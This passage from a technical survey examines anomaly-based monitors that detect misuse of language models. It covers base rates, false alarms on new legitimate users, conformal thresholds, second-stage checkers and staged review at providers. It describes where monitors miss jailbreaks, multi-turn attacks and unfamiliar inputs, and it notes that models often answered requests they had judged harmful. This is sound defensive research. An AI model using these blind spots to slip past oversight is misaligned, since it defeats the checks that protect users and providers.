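The chance that a request is misuse depends on how common similar requests are in both legitimate use and misuse. Let $p_0(x)$ be the share of legitimate use that falls in a small region around request $x$, let $p_1(x)$ be the same share for misuse, and let $\pi$ be the share of all traffic that is misuse. Then

$$P(\text{misuse} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_1(x)}{\pi\, p_1(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_0(x)}$$

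A benign-only monitor estimates $p_0$ from past use and does not estimate $p_1$. When new customers arrive, its estimate of $p_0$ is also out of date. The table uses invented figures, and its anomaly score is $-\log p_0$, with $p_0$ estimated from the training examples.

| | Midwife's question | Ransomware request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of benign training examples nearby | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Share of current legitimate use nearby | 2% | 0.01% |
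| Share of misuse nearby | 0.01% | 5% |
| Anomaly score | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Probability of misuse, if 1% of traffic is misuse | 0.005% | 83% |

Any threshold treats the two requests alike. This score would rank requests in order of their probability of misuse only if misuse were spread evenly over the whole space and legitimate use had not changed.

The choice of representation can reduce the problem. A multilingual embedding model may place a Swahili question near an English one with the same meaning, in which case the new language affects the anomaly score less than the new profession does. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for monitors that look for harmful behaviour by language models. It includes 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili to measure false alarms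 from this kind of change.

### JailDAM and medical images

*JailDAM* (Nian and colleagues, 2025) introduced a detector for image-and-text models that needs no harmful training data and no access to the model's internals. It computes features of each input using an adaptive memory and CLIP, a separate network that embeds images and text. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct these features for benign inputs, and JailDAM flags inputs whose features it reconstructs poorly.

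*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested how JailDAM handles harmless inputs that differ from its training data. The researchers trained JailDAM's autoencoder on 80% of MM-Vet, a set of general questions about pictures. They first tested it on the other 20% and on harmful inputs from MM-SafetyBench. They then added harmless inputs from two datasets the autoencoder had not seen: medical images paired with questions from VQA-RAD, and text-only instructions from Alpaca.

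| Benign test inputs | AUROC | Precision | Misuse caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.913 | 0.949 | 97.6% |
| Familiar, medical and text-only | 0.706 | 0.569 | 94.5% |

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, so in the second test more than two in five flags were false alarms. The autoencoder's average reconstruction error was 0.099 for familiar benign inputs, 0.158 for harmful inputs and 0.166 for harmless questions about medical images, so it reconstructed the medical questions slightly worse than it did misuse.

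The fall in precision probably overstates the damage, because precision also depends on how many benign inputs a test contains. A monitor that catches 1,000 cases of misuse and flags 5% of benign inputs has a precision of 95% if there are 1,000 benign inputs, and 67% if there are 10,000. AUROC does not depend on the ratio of benign to harmful inputs, so its fall is better evidence of the damage.

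The text-only instructions were also new to the autoencoder, but its errors on them stayed low. The researchers say this is because these instructions are simpler. A provider therefore can't predict which new customers will trigger false alarms just from how different their work seems.

### Two new kinds of ordinary text

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on the language-model detectors compared in the previous section. They added two benign datasets that were not in the training data: 10,042 examples from HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and 43,835 ordinary requests for help from hh-rlhf. The table gives results for their cluster-based frequency-mask method. The last two columns show the effect of an adjustment that uses labelled examples, explained below.

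| Model | AUROC | New benign use flagged | AUROC, adjusted | New benign use flagged, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 | 92.0% | 0.986 | 0.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 73.0% | 0.973 | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | 15.5% | 0.978 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 83.2% | 0.985 | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.750 | 12.3% | 0.969 | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 62.2% | 0.962 | 2.6% |

The threshold is set to flag 5% of familiar benign use, and the share of new benign use flagged is measured at that threshold. Without the adjustment, AUROC was below 0.5 on three models, meaning the detector usually ranked misuse as more normal than benign use. The learned-mask method, which had the best average in the main comparison, did even worse, with AUROCs from 0.308 to 0.476 across the six models.

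More than half of the benign examples in this test came from the two new collections, a larger change than most services would see at once. If the new use made up 5% of legitimate traffic, the Qwen2 detector would flag about 9% of legitimate requests instead of 5%. But half of the false alarms would be on the new customers' requests, and the detector would flag nearly everything they sent.

Chen and colleagues warn that an operator might respond by loosening the threshold, which would also let more misuse through. They advise against using such detectors on their own in place of supervised ones.

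### Adjusting each cluster with labelled examples

The adjustment keeps the detector as it is and rescales its scores. If $s(x)$ is the anomaly score of an input in cluster $c$, the new score is

$$g(x) = a_c\, s(x) + b_c$$

Logistic regression fits the slope $a_c$ and the offset $b_c$ so that $g$ predicts whether an input is misuse. Using the same positive slope and the same offset for every cluster would not change the ranking of inputs, so AUROC would stay the same.

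Suppose a harmful request scores 10 in one cluster and a midwife's question scores 12 in another. Labelled examples show that high-scoring requests in the midwife's cluster are usually harmless, so the fit gives both clusters a slope of 0.5 but an offset of −2 for the first cluster and −8 for the midwife's. The harmful request now scores 3 and the midwife's question scores −2.

Many clusters have few or no labelled examples, so Chen and colleagues first fit one slope and one offset to all the labelled data. They then fit a slope and offset for each cluster, with a penalty for departing from the shared values. A cluster with no labelled examples keeps the shared values. The slope can also be negative, which helps in clusters where misuse lies closer to the centre than benign use does.

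The method works because misuse and new benign use mostly fell into different clusters. Misuse was concentrated in a few clusters, and new benign use was even more concentrated, with one to three clusters holding half of it on every model. None of these was among the clusters that held half of the misuse.

Because it uses these labels, the method is no longer benign-only. Chen and colleagues used 1% of the misuse and 1% of the new benign examples, along with half of the familiar benign examples held out from training. The test set was so large that 1% of the misuse was about 3,100 examples, at least six times as many as were used to train each of Wang and colleagues' probes. With only about ten labelled examples of each kind, AUROC was between 0.730 and 0.892, still better than without the adjustment on every model. A probe trained with labels scored 0.953 to 0.981 on the test used for the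 adjusted detector, so building on the benign-only detector brought at most a small gain.

The labelled and test examples also came from the same two new collections. The result shows that a provider can correct false alarms on a new kind of use after labelling some of it, but not how the adjusted detector would treat the next new profession.

### How benchmarks hide the false alarms

Most benchmarks do not reveal this problem. Researchers often take safe examples from one set of collections and harmful examples from another. They fit the detector to some of the safe examples and test it on the remaining safe examples and the harmful ones. A detector can then score well just by recognising the collections it was fitted to.

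JailDAM's original test was easy in this way. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* fitted two simple benign-only detectors to the same 414 safe inputs, using activations from the image-and-text model LLaVA. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.994 and distance to the nearest neighbours had 0.964, compared with 0.955 for JailDAM. The safe and harmful collections formed clearly separate groups in a plot of the activations, but the groups overlapped substantially when the plot covered a wider range of collections.

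Fomin measured how accurately a classifier could identify which collection a prompt came from. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time using sparse autoencoder features and 89.1% of the time using raw activations. Of the 17 collections in the main test, six contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts, so identifying the source of a prompt from any of these eleven is enough to tell whether it is an attack.

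Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test removes this advantage by testing probes only on collections excluded from their training data. Across four models, it lowered AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Probes trained partly on Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of other Enron emails, but probes trained without any Enron emails flagged 17.4%. On other benign collections excluded from training, the false-alarm rate was between 0.4% and 7.6%.

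Fomin's probes were trained on labelled attacks, so we can't assume a drop of the same size for one-class methods. The underlying problem probably affects one-class methods more, because a benign-only detector counts any unfamiliar style as an anomaly, whereas a probe trained on many collections can learn to ignore a style that appears in both benign prompts and attacks. LatentBiopsy's apparent success on prompts that ended with a full stop is a small example.

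For a one-class method, the matching test is to leave one benign collection out of fitting and then count its examples as benign in the evaluation. Chen and colleagues do this in their test with HellaSwag and hh-rlhf, but not in their main comparison, which avoids only part of the problem by taking some safe and harmful examples from the same benchmarks. If all the benign examples in a test come from familiar collections, a high AUROC is evidence only about familiar users.

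Better training methods may not fix this. Fomin tried seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data, such as giving small collections more weight. The best raised accuracy on unseen collections by 0.7 percentage points. Another removed the 16 directions that best identified a prompt's source. This lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points, improving detection of one collection of attacks by 21.4 points but worsening detection of another by 34.4. The information that identifies a collection seems to overlap with the information that identifies harm, so removing the first also damages the second.

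### Broader benign data and retraining

The simplest remedy is to collect more varied benign data before fitting the detector, which should help with any use the new data cover. But Chen and colleagues had already trained their detectors on about 165,000 varied examples, and most of the detectors still failed on everyday scenes and ordinary requests for help. Public collections are also unlikely to include customers' private work, and nobody can collect examples from a profession that has not yet started using the system.

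A provider can instead retrain the monitor after the new use appears. Feng and colleagues suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data so that the monitor stops flagging them. Someone first has to confirm that they are harmless, because automatically adding every large new group of anomalies would also train the monitor to accept a large new campaign of misuse. Until the review and retraining are finished, the monitor will keep wrongly flagging the new customers.

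How quickly retraining helps depends on how the monitor represents benign use. Suppose reviewers approve 300 of the midwives' questions and add them to 165,000 older examples. A nearest-neighbour method benefits immediately, because similar questions now have approved examples nearby. A method with 50 clusters may not give the 300 questions their own centre, because the average cluster holds 3,300 examples. Adding them would also barely change its threshold. They make up less than 0.2% of the data, so the monitor could flag all of them and still meet a 5% false positive rate overall.

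Another option is to combine the anomaly detector with a guard model. When Feng and colleagues did this, average detection of unfamiliar types of harm rose from 39% with the guard model alone to 45% with both. They set their thresholds on familiar safe conversations, so these figures do not account for false alarms on new legitimate use. Those false alarms are measured separately, on the Swahili conversations.

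### Comparing distance to benign use with distance to known misuse

A contrastive score compares an input's distance from benign examples with its distance from known misuse. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* proposes two versions for image-and-text models. One describes each benign or harmful dataset $d$ by a mean $\mu_d$ and a covariance $\Sigma_d$, and computes

$$s(x) = \min_{d\,\in\,\text{benign}} D(x;\, \mu_d, \Sigma_d) \;-\; \min_{d\,\in\,\text{harmful}} D(x;\, \mu_d, \Sigma_d)$$

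where $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance. The other version uses the distances to the 50th-nearest benign example and the 50th-nearest harmful one:

$$s(x) = \|z - z^{\text{benign}}_{(50)}\| - \|z - z^{\text{harmful}}_{(50)}\|$$

Here $z$ is the input's position after scaling to length 1. In both versions, a high score means the input is closer to known misuse.

Suppose the midwife's question and the ransomware request are both at a distance of 9 from benign use, so a benign-only monitor gives both a score of 9. If the question is at a distance of 14 from known misuse and the ransomware request is at a distance of 3, their contrastive scores are 9 − 14 = −5 and 9 − 3 = 6.

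The score is presented as an approximation to the logarithm of $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$, which the benign-only monitor lacks. For Gaussian data, the exact log ratio uses squared distances and a correction for the size of each covariance, so it can rank inputs differently from the score.

Before measuring distances, the researchers choose a layer of the model where paired harmless and harmful prompts are well separated. They then train a small network to compress that layer's activations to 256 numbers while keeping different datasets apart and pushing the averages of benign and harmful examples away from each other. Both steps therefore use examples labelled as harmful, as does the score itself.

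The training data contained 1,000 benign and 1,000 harmful examples. All the benign test examples came from collections absent from the training data, including questions from blind people about photographs they had taken. The researchers built a contrastive version of JailDAM by training a second autoencoder on harmful examples and subtracting its reconstruction error. For each new method, the table gives results from whichever of the three reported layers had the highest AUROC.

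| Detector | Model | AUROC | Misuse caught | Benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | None needed | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| Contrastive JailDAM | None needed | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| Contrastive neighbours | LLaVA | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Contrastive Mahalanobis | LLaVA | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| Contrastive neighbours | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| Contrastive Mahalanobis | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |

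Adding harmful examples clearly improved the ranking of inputs but did less to reduce the false alarms that motivated the method. For JailDAM, almost all the benefit came from catching more misuse, while the false positive rate fell by less than three percentage points. The Mahalanobis version on Qwen2.5-VL still flagged nearly a quarter of unfamiliar benign inputs.

These false positive rates are high partly because the researchers set the thresholds on data like the training data. An AUROC near 0.99 does not show that the detector would still catch most misuse at a false positive rate below 1%, although the researchers argue that it does. A detector could catch no misuse until it flagged 1% of benign inputs and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

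Comparison with known misuse also brings back a weakness of guard models, which is that they can miss new kinds of attack. A new attack might be 9 from benign use and 14 from known misuse, which would give it the same score of −5 as the midwife's question. In the researchers' tests, both versions failed to detect attacks that build up to a harmful request over several turns of conversation when the training data contained no examples of them. Adding five to ten examples improved detection sharply, so the method can adapt quickly once someone has noticed the new attack.

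Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test included a similar detector, which compares a prompt's Mahalanobis distances to the average benign and the average malicious prompt. Its false positive rate on Enron emails was about ten percentage points lower than the ordinary probe's. But on BIPIA, a collection made up mostly of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, it was right only 32% of the time, compared with 63% for the probe. Its overall accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for the probe.

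### When harmful examples add little

Tests of the Safety Pattern Auto-Encoder, which learns to rebuild a list of layer-by-layer harm probabilities, appear to contradict these results. Liang and colleagues tested it on harmless art, computer science and mathematics questions from MMMU, a collection of difficult questions with pictures. The table gives average anomaly scores. The safe test inputs come from MM-Vet2, which also supplied the examples used to set the threshold.

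| Model | Safe test inputs | Art | Computer science | Mathematics | Attacks, lowest to highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.104 | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.480–0.897 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.105 | 0.062 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.382–0.834 |
| CogVLM | 0.079 | 0.033 | 0.078 | 0.105 | 0.225–0.539 |

The unfamiliar questions scored about the same as the safe test inputs, or lower. Liang and colleagues report averages and spreads but not false positive rates. If the scores follow normal distributions, the thresholds would flag at most about 5% of the questions in any of these subjects.

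They also tried adding harmful examples to the auto-encoder's training. The new loss still rewards accurate reconstruction of safe inputs, but adds a penalty when the error on an unsafe input is below 2:

$$E_{\text{safe}} + 0.1 \times \max(0,\; 2 - E_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Here $E$ is the average squared reconstruction error. This change did not consistently improve detection. Average AUROC rose from 0.982 to 0.985 on LLaVA and from 0.970 to 0.971 on CogVLM, but fell from 0.984 to 0.973 on Qwen2.5-VL. On all three models, the detector got better at catching MML attacks and worse at catching JOOD attacks, which transform the input into an unfamiliar form.

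The contradiction with the contrastive results is mostly resolved because the classifiers that supply the auto-encoder's inputs have already learned from labelled harmful examples. A mathematics question may be unfamiliar, but if the classifiers give it a low probability of harm at every layer, its list of probabilities resembles those of other safe inputs. Training the auto-encoder on harmful examples as well then adds little. Without the classifiers, as described earlier, the auto-encoder did worse than chance.

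JailDAM and the frequency mask had no such filter for harm, and both failed on new benign data. The evidence therefore favours using some labelled examples of harm, either in the features or in the score. Which of the two is better is less clear, because no study here compared them on the same new users.

Liang and colleagues' detector still makes some of the same mistakes. On LLaVA, a harmless request for Python code to reproduce a figure scored higher than an MML attack meant to elicit instructions for getting into someone's digital assistant. Art, computer science and mathematics are also fairly easy cases, because questions about them rarely sound dangerous. A toxicologist's questions about lethal doses would be a harder test, since classifiers trained on AdvBench's harmful commands might give those questions a high probability of harm.

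## Setting the threshold and acting on a flag

An anomaly score only ranks requests. The provider still has to choose the score at which the monitor flags a request and decide what to do about the customer who sent it.

### Choosing a threshold from held-out scores

To aim for a 5% false positive rate, the provider scores 1,000 benign requests and sets the threshold just below the 50th highest score. These requests must not have been used to fit the monitor.

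The resulting rate is an estimate, and at strict thresholds it depends on very few examples. With 500 held-out requests and a target of 1%, only five lie above the threshold. Even if the 500 are a fair sample, the true rate would fall between about 0.4% and 1.8% nine times out of ten. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) reports a similar spread for detectors of AI-written text. Its thresholds allowed at most five false positives among 500 human-written texts, but in tests involving Granite and Mistral models, they flagged between 0.4% and 2.4% of new human-written texts.

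A provider can allow for this uncertainty by using an upper limit on the false positive rate. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) derives a limit that holds for every threshold at once, with a chosen level of confidence, so the provider can look at the scores before choosing a threshold without invalidating the limit.

When a one-class SVM is trained on a finite sample, $\nu$ limits only the share of training examples left outside the learned region. It does not limit the share of new benign requests that are flagged, although *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 1999) presents it as the probability, fixed in advance, that a new example from the same source falls outside the region. An overfitted monitor can therefore still flag nearly every new benign request, and only held-out scores would reveal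 this.

Changing $\nu$ also changes the shape of the boundary, because $\nu$ limits how much weight any one example can have, while moving the threshold after training doesn't change the scores. The provider can therefore tune $\nu$ like any other model setting, as Ganguly and colleagues do using accuracy on validation data, and then set the threshold separately. With the default $\nu$ of 0.5 in scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.OneClassSVM*, a widely used implementation, the built-in boundary could leave out up to half of the training examples.

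A threshold set on held-out scores fixes the false positive rate only while benign use stays the same, because after a shift the held-out examples no longer represent the customers. One easy way to detect a shift is to track the share of all traffic that the monitor flags. If misuse is very rare, this share almost equals the false positive rate, so a rise from 5% to 7% probably means that benign use has changed. But a small group of new customers would barely change the overall share.

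Providers with labelled misuse can weigh false alarms against misses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the two errors, with the most weight on false alarms about ordinary requests. A provider with only benign data can't estimate its misses, so it can't set a threshold this way.

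### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, 1,000 of them misuse. Its detector catches 72.5% of misuse at a 5% false positive rate, about what the Gaussian mixture achieved on GPT-oss in Chen and colleagues' comparison. The table also shows a stricter threshold with two assumed detection rates. One of these, 20%, is close to the 19% of GCG attacks that MTK caught at a 0.1% false positive rate.

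| FPR | TPR | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Misuse missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72.5% | 725 | 499,950 | 1 in 690 | 275 |
| 0.1% | 20% (assumed) | 200 | 9,999 | 1 in 51 | 800 |
| 0.1% | 72.5% (assumed) | 725 | 9,999 | 1 in 15 | 275 |

At 15 minutes per flag, reviewing every flag in the first row would take about 125,000 hours. The stricter threshold cuts the work by 98%, but if detection falls to 20%, four in five cases of misuse go unflagged.

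The false positive rate would have to be about 0.007% for half of the flags to be correct at a detection rate of 72.5%. Even measuring a rate that low is hard, because 100,000 held-out benign conversations would produce only about seven flags.

### Who gets the false alarms

An overall rate also hides how false alarms are distributed. Suppose one group of customers, perhaps the midwives writing in Swahili, accounts for 3% of benign use, and the monitor flags everything they send. If it flags about 2% of everyone else's requests, the overall rate is

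$$0.03 \times 100\% + 0.97 \times 2.06\% = 5\%$$

The monitor meets its target, but 3% of the traffic receives 60% of the false alarms, which makes the service unusable for that group. The Llama 3 detector described earlier also spread its false alarms very unevenly across its clusters.

The provider could instead set a separate threshold for each region, so that the monitor flags 5% of the benign requests there. If the midwives have their own region, their threshold rises until 95% of their requests pass. Misuse that falls in their region then becomes harder to catch, and customers in regions that had no false alarms start to get them.

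Separate thresholds require enough held-out examples in each region. Dividing 20,000 examples evenly among 100 regions leaves 200 in each, which is enough for a rough 5% threshold based on ten examples. A 0.1% threshold would have to lie above all 200, and there would be no data to determine how far above. Rare kinds of use, which most need their own threshold, have the fewest examples.

The regions must also match the groups that suffer from false alarms. If the midwives fall into a region that holds 60% of benign use, they make up 5% of that region's benign use, and a threshold that flags 5% of it could still flag every request they send. The provider can check for this by measuring false alarms for each language, profession or product, if it has that information.

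### Turning a score into a conformal p-value

Conformal methods make the guarantee behind a held-out threshold precise. The provider fits the detector on one part of its benign data and scores the other part, called the calibration set. If the calibration scores are $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a new request scores $s(x)$, its conformal p-value is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \ge s(x)}{n + 1}$$

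With 999 calibration examples, a request that scores below only four of them has a p-value of 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the request is benign and comes from the same source as the calibration examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so a p-value this low occurs 0.5% of the time. Flagging every request with a p-value of 0.05 or less therefore gives a false positive rate of at most 5%, whatever detector produced the scores.

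This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the provider might have drawn. Bates and colleagues point out that this may not satisfy a company that has only one set, because an unlucky set can keep the false positive rate too high for as long as the company uses it. Their adjusted p-values prevent this with a chosen probability, such as 90%, but can catch fewer outliers.

In the example with 10 million conversations, about 50,000 benign ones would have a p-value of 0.005 or less, so a p-value of 0.005 does not mean that the request has a 99.5% chance of being misuse.

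### Controlling the share of false flags

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of flags that are wrong. It suits decisions where each flag takes a lot of work to follow up. Bates and colleagues give the example of a suspicious financial transaction, which someone may have to review by hand before contacting the customer.

The standard way to control the FDR is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works on a batch of $m$ requests. The provider chooses a target $\alpha$, sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$. It then flags the $k$ requests with the lowest p-values.

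With ten requests and a target of 20%, the limits for the p-values, from lowest to highest, are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and so on. If the four lowest p-values are 0.03, 0.035, 0.05 and 0.09, and the rest are above 0.2, the third is the last one within its limit. The procedure therefore flags the three requests with the lowest p-values, even though the lowest, 0.03, is above its own limit of 0.02.

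*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the p-values in a batch depend on one another because they all use the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain few high scores, every p-value comes out too low. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the average FDR at or below the target, because the p-values tend to err in the same direction.

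Other procedures, such as Fisher's combination test, fail to keep false alarms at the intended rate. Fisher's test combines many p-values into a single test of whether a batch contains any outliers, and a provider might use it to check a day's traffic. When there are three times as many requests as calibration examples, a version designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time.

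Rare misuse creates a harder problem. No conformal p-value can be below $1/(n+1)$. As Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, show, the procedure must therefore flag at least

$$\frac{m}{\alpha(n+1)}$$

requests or none at all. For 10 million conversations, a 10% target and 2,000 calibration examples, the minimum is about 50,000 flags. Since only 1,000 conversations are misuse, the procedure would almost always flag nothing. Lowering the minimum to 1,000 flags requires about 100,000 calibration examples, and for the procedure to flag exactly 1,000 conversations, each would have to score higher than every calibration example.

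A simulation in *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) illustrates the effect. Each batch had 200 items, ten of them outliers, and the FDR target was 10%. The best conformal method caught 7.3% of the outliers with 400 reference examples, 40.5% with 1,000 and 52.0% with 2,000. It used half of the reference examples for calibration, so with 400 it could flag either no items or at least ten.

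Deng and Fu also study getting round the minimum by adding a random amount to each p-value's rank, so that the p-value can fall between the usual steps. This can produce flags where the ordinary method can't, but it doesn't generally make up for a small calibration set. Giving the highest scores the most favourable random draws can break the guarantee, even though it seems sensible.

### An experiment with malicious prompts

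Splitting the benign data leaves fewer examples for both fitting and calibration. Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, use all the benign data for both. In one version, their method fits a detector to the benign reference prompts and one new prompt together, without distinguishing between them. If the new prompt is benign, its score is comparable with the reference scores even though it helped to fit the detector.

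P-values computed this way can violate the conditions of the Benjamini–Hochberg proof, so the method uses e-values instead. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 for a benign prompt. The method flags the largest group of $k$ prompts whose e-values are all at least $m/(\alpha k)$. For example, to flag 20 of 100 prompts at a 10% target, each of the 20 needs an e-value of at least 50.

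Lee and colleagues tested the method on the prompts and embeddings that Ayub and Majumdar published. In each trial, they drew 2,000 benign prompts as reference data and a test set of 80 benign and 20 malicious prompts. The 12 candidate detectors paired three embedding models with isolation forests of four sizes. For each test prompt, the method combined the scores of the three candidates that seemed likely to flag the most prompts.

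Across 1,000 trials at each FDR target from 10% to 40%, this method generally caught more malicious prompts than methods that split the reference data, even when those methods used whichever candidate was best in hindsight. The result supports using all the reference data, but it doesn't show that anomaly detection catches most misuse. Even classifiers trained on labelled examples separated these prompts only moderately well.

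The test was also much easier than monitoring a real service. One prompt in five was malicious, compared with one in 10,000 in the example above, so the minimum number of flags was no obstacle. The reference prompts and the benign test prompts came from the same pool, which satisfied the exchangeability assumption that swapping a new benign request with a reference request makes no statistical difference.

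Lee and colleagues warn that exchangeability fails if the provider collects its benign prompts from only some of its users, because other users' benign prompts may look different. They propose weighting each example by how common such requests are in current use relative to the reference data. The provider has to know these weights, and weighting cannot correct for a language, such as Swahili, that is missing from the reference data.

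### Checking a flag a second time

With so many false flags, the provider needs a cheap way to discard most of them. It can send each flagged request to a guard model or a general language model, and act only if this checker also objects. *Agentic Security* (2026), which covers language models in penetration testing, gives the formula for two checks that make independent errors:

$$\text{odds that a flag is right} = \Omega \times \frac{\text{TPR}_1}{\text{FPR}_1} \times \frac{\text{TPR}_2}{\text{FPR}_2}$$

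Here $\Omega$ is the odds of misuse before any check, about 1 to 10,000 in the example. The anomaly detector multiplies these odds by 72.5/5, or 14.5. A checker that catches 90% of misuse and flags 1% of benign requests then multiplies the odds by 90. That leaves about 650 correct flags and 5,000 false ones, so roughly one flag in nine is correct.

The checker can't recover the 275 cases that the anomaly detector missed. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) makes the same point about a language model that reviews the findings of a web security scanner. The anomaly detector's threshold therefore has to be loose enough to catch most misuse, even if that produces many false flags.

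Independence between the detector's errors and the checker's is a strong assumption. *Agentic Security* warns that two differently prompted versions of one model tend to fail on the same inputs, and that a checker that always repeats the detector's errors adds nothing. An anomaly detector and a guard model work differently, but an odd-looking benign request might still mislead both.

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared possible checkers in January and February 2025. They asked general language models to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one, and tested five specialised products on the same prompts. The table shows some of the results.

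| Checker | Type | Direct harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

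The paper's main table has the two detection columns reversed. This is almost certainly a labelling mistake, because the paper's breakdown by type of harm shows LLM Guard catching almost no direct requests.

Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting misuse requires general ability, and that specialised products often recognise only the form of known attacks. The best of these products, NeMo, was built on a general model, GPT-3.5. The comparison slightly favours GPT-4 because it helped to label the prompts. The general models often answered requests that they classified as harmful when asked to judge them. Mistral Large did so more than half the time. A separate check can therefore help even when it uses the same model as the assistant.

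Newer results only partly support this conclusion. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 checkers. On direct harmful requests, the specialised Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% and flagged none of the 300 benign prompts. The general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5%, flagged 0.3% of the benign prompts and took almost four times as long. Two specialised detectors also performed best on prompt injection.

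General models did better than specialised checkers on jailbreaks. When Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests into the form of a jailbreak, the median specialised checker flagged 50.4% of them and the median general model flagged 14.2%. These rates may be a better estimate of a second check's false positives than the near-zero rates on ordinary prompts, because the harmless requests that an anomaly detector passes on are unusual. In these tests, GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% of jailbreaks and flagged 12.5% of harmless requests. At those rates, only about one in 100 of the flags that pass both checks would be correct.

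### Staged review in deployed systems

Large providers already use staged checks, although their detectors train on labelled harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange using the assistant's activations and passes suspicious exchanges to a fine-tuned language model. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the language model at 0.45.

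The team ran this system on real traffic for a month. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, but the system refused only 0.05%. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have been intolerable, but most of the people it flagged would have noticed nothing under this system. The 0.05% includes any real misuse, so it isn't a false positive rate. The probe's errors also overlapped less with a separate language model's errors than two such models' errors overlapped with each other, which supports combining different kinds of detector.

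Google DeepMind's design sets two thresholds on a probe's score. It accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Kramár and colleagues report a lower error rate than with the probe or the language model alone, with the language model handling about 8% of requests, but the error bars were wide.

A benign-only monitor could use the lower threshold but probably not the upper one, because a request with a very high anomaly score still needs a check by something that can recognise harm.

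### From review to a ban

The remaining flags can go to human reviewers, who can see the whole conversation and the account's history. Since their time is limited, a provider might set the threshold according to how many cases they can handle. More severe measures should require stronger evidence, because a mistaken delay of a few seconds does a customer little harm, while a mistaken ban may make them lose their work. An anomaly score alone is weak grounds for anything beyond a further check.

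Counting flags per account does not solve this. If the monitor independently flags 2% of benign requests, a rule that suspends accounts after three flags would suspend about 32% of customers who send 100 benign requests. It would suspend every midwife in the earlier example after three requests, because the monitor wrongly flags each one for the same reason. Repeated flags for the same unfamiliar topic are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. A temporary limit on the number of requests can contain a suspected campaign while a reviewer checks whether the requests are misuse or benign.

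### Using false alarms to improve a classifier

The security company Sophos found a use for the benign requests that anomaly detectors flag. *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25* (Gelman and Bergeron, 2025) describes a system for classifying command lines, the typed instructions that run programs on a computer. The system tended to mistake rare and complicated benign commands for attacks because its training data had too few of them.

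Throughout January 2025, Gelman and Bergeron ran three anomaly detectors each day on about 50 million different command lines. They removed near-duplicates and had OpenAI's o3-mini model label the remaining anomalies as benign or malicious. When human analysts checked a full week of anomalies, nearly all the benign labels were correct. The researchers then added the benign anomalies to the classifier's training data.

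On an expert-labelled test set drawn mostly from real incidents, the classifier's AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.894. A scaled-down version, which sampled 4 million command lines a day and used embeddings, reached 0.806. A classifier whose original labels came from simple text-matching rules improved less. Its AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.769 with the full data and did not change with the scaled-down version.

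All versions scored above 0.997 on ordinary traffic from the three weeks after training, so testing on that traffic alone would have hidden the improvement. Gelman and Bergeron say that the method greatly reduces false positives, but they report AUROC, not the false positive rate.

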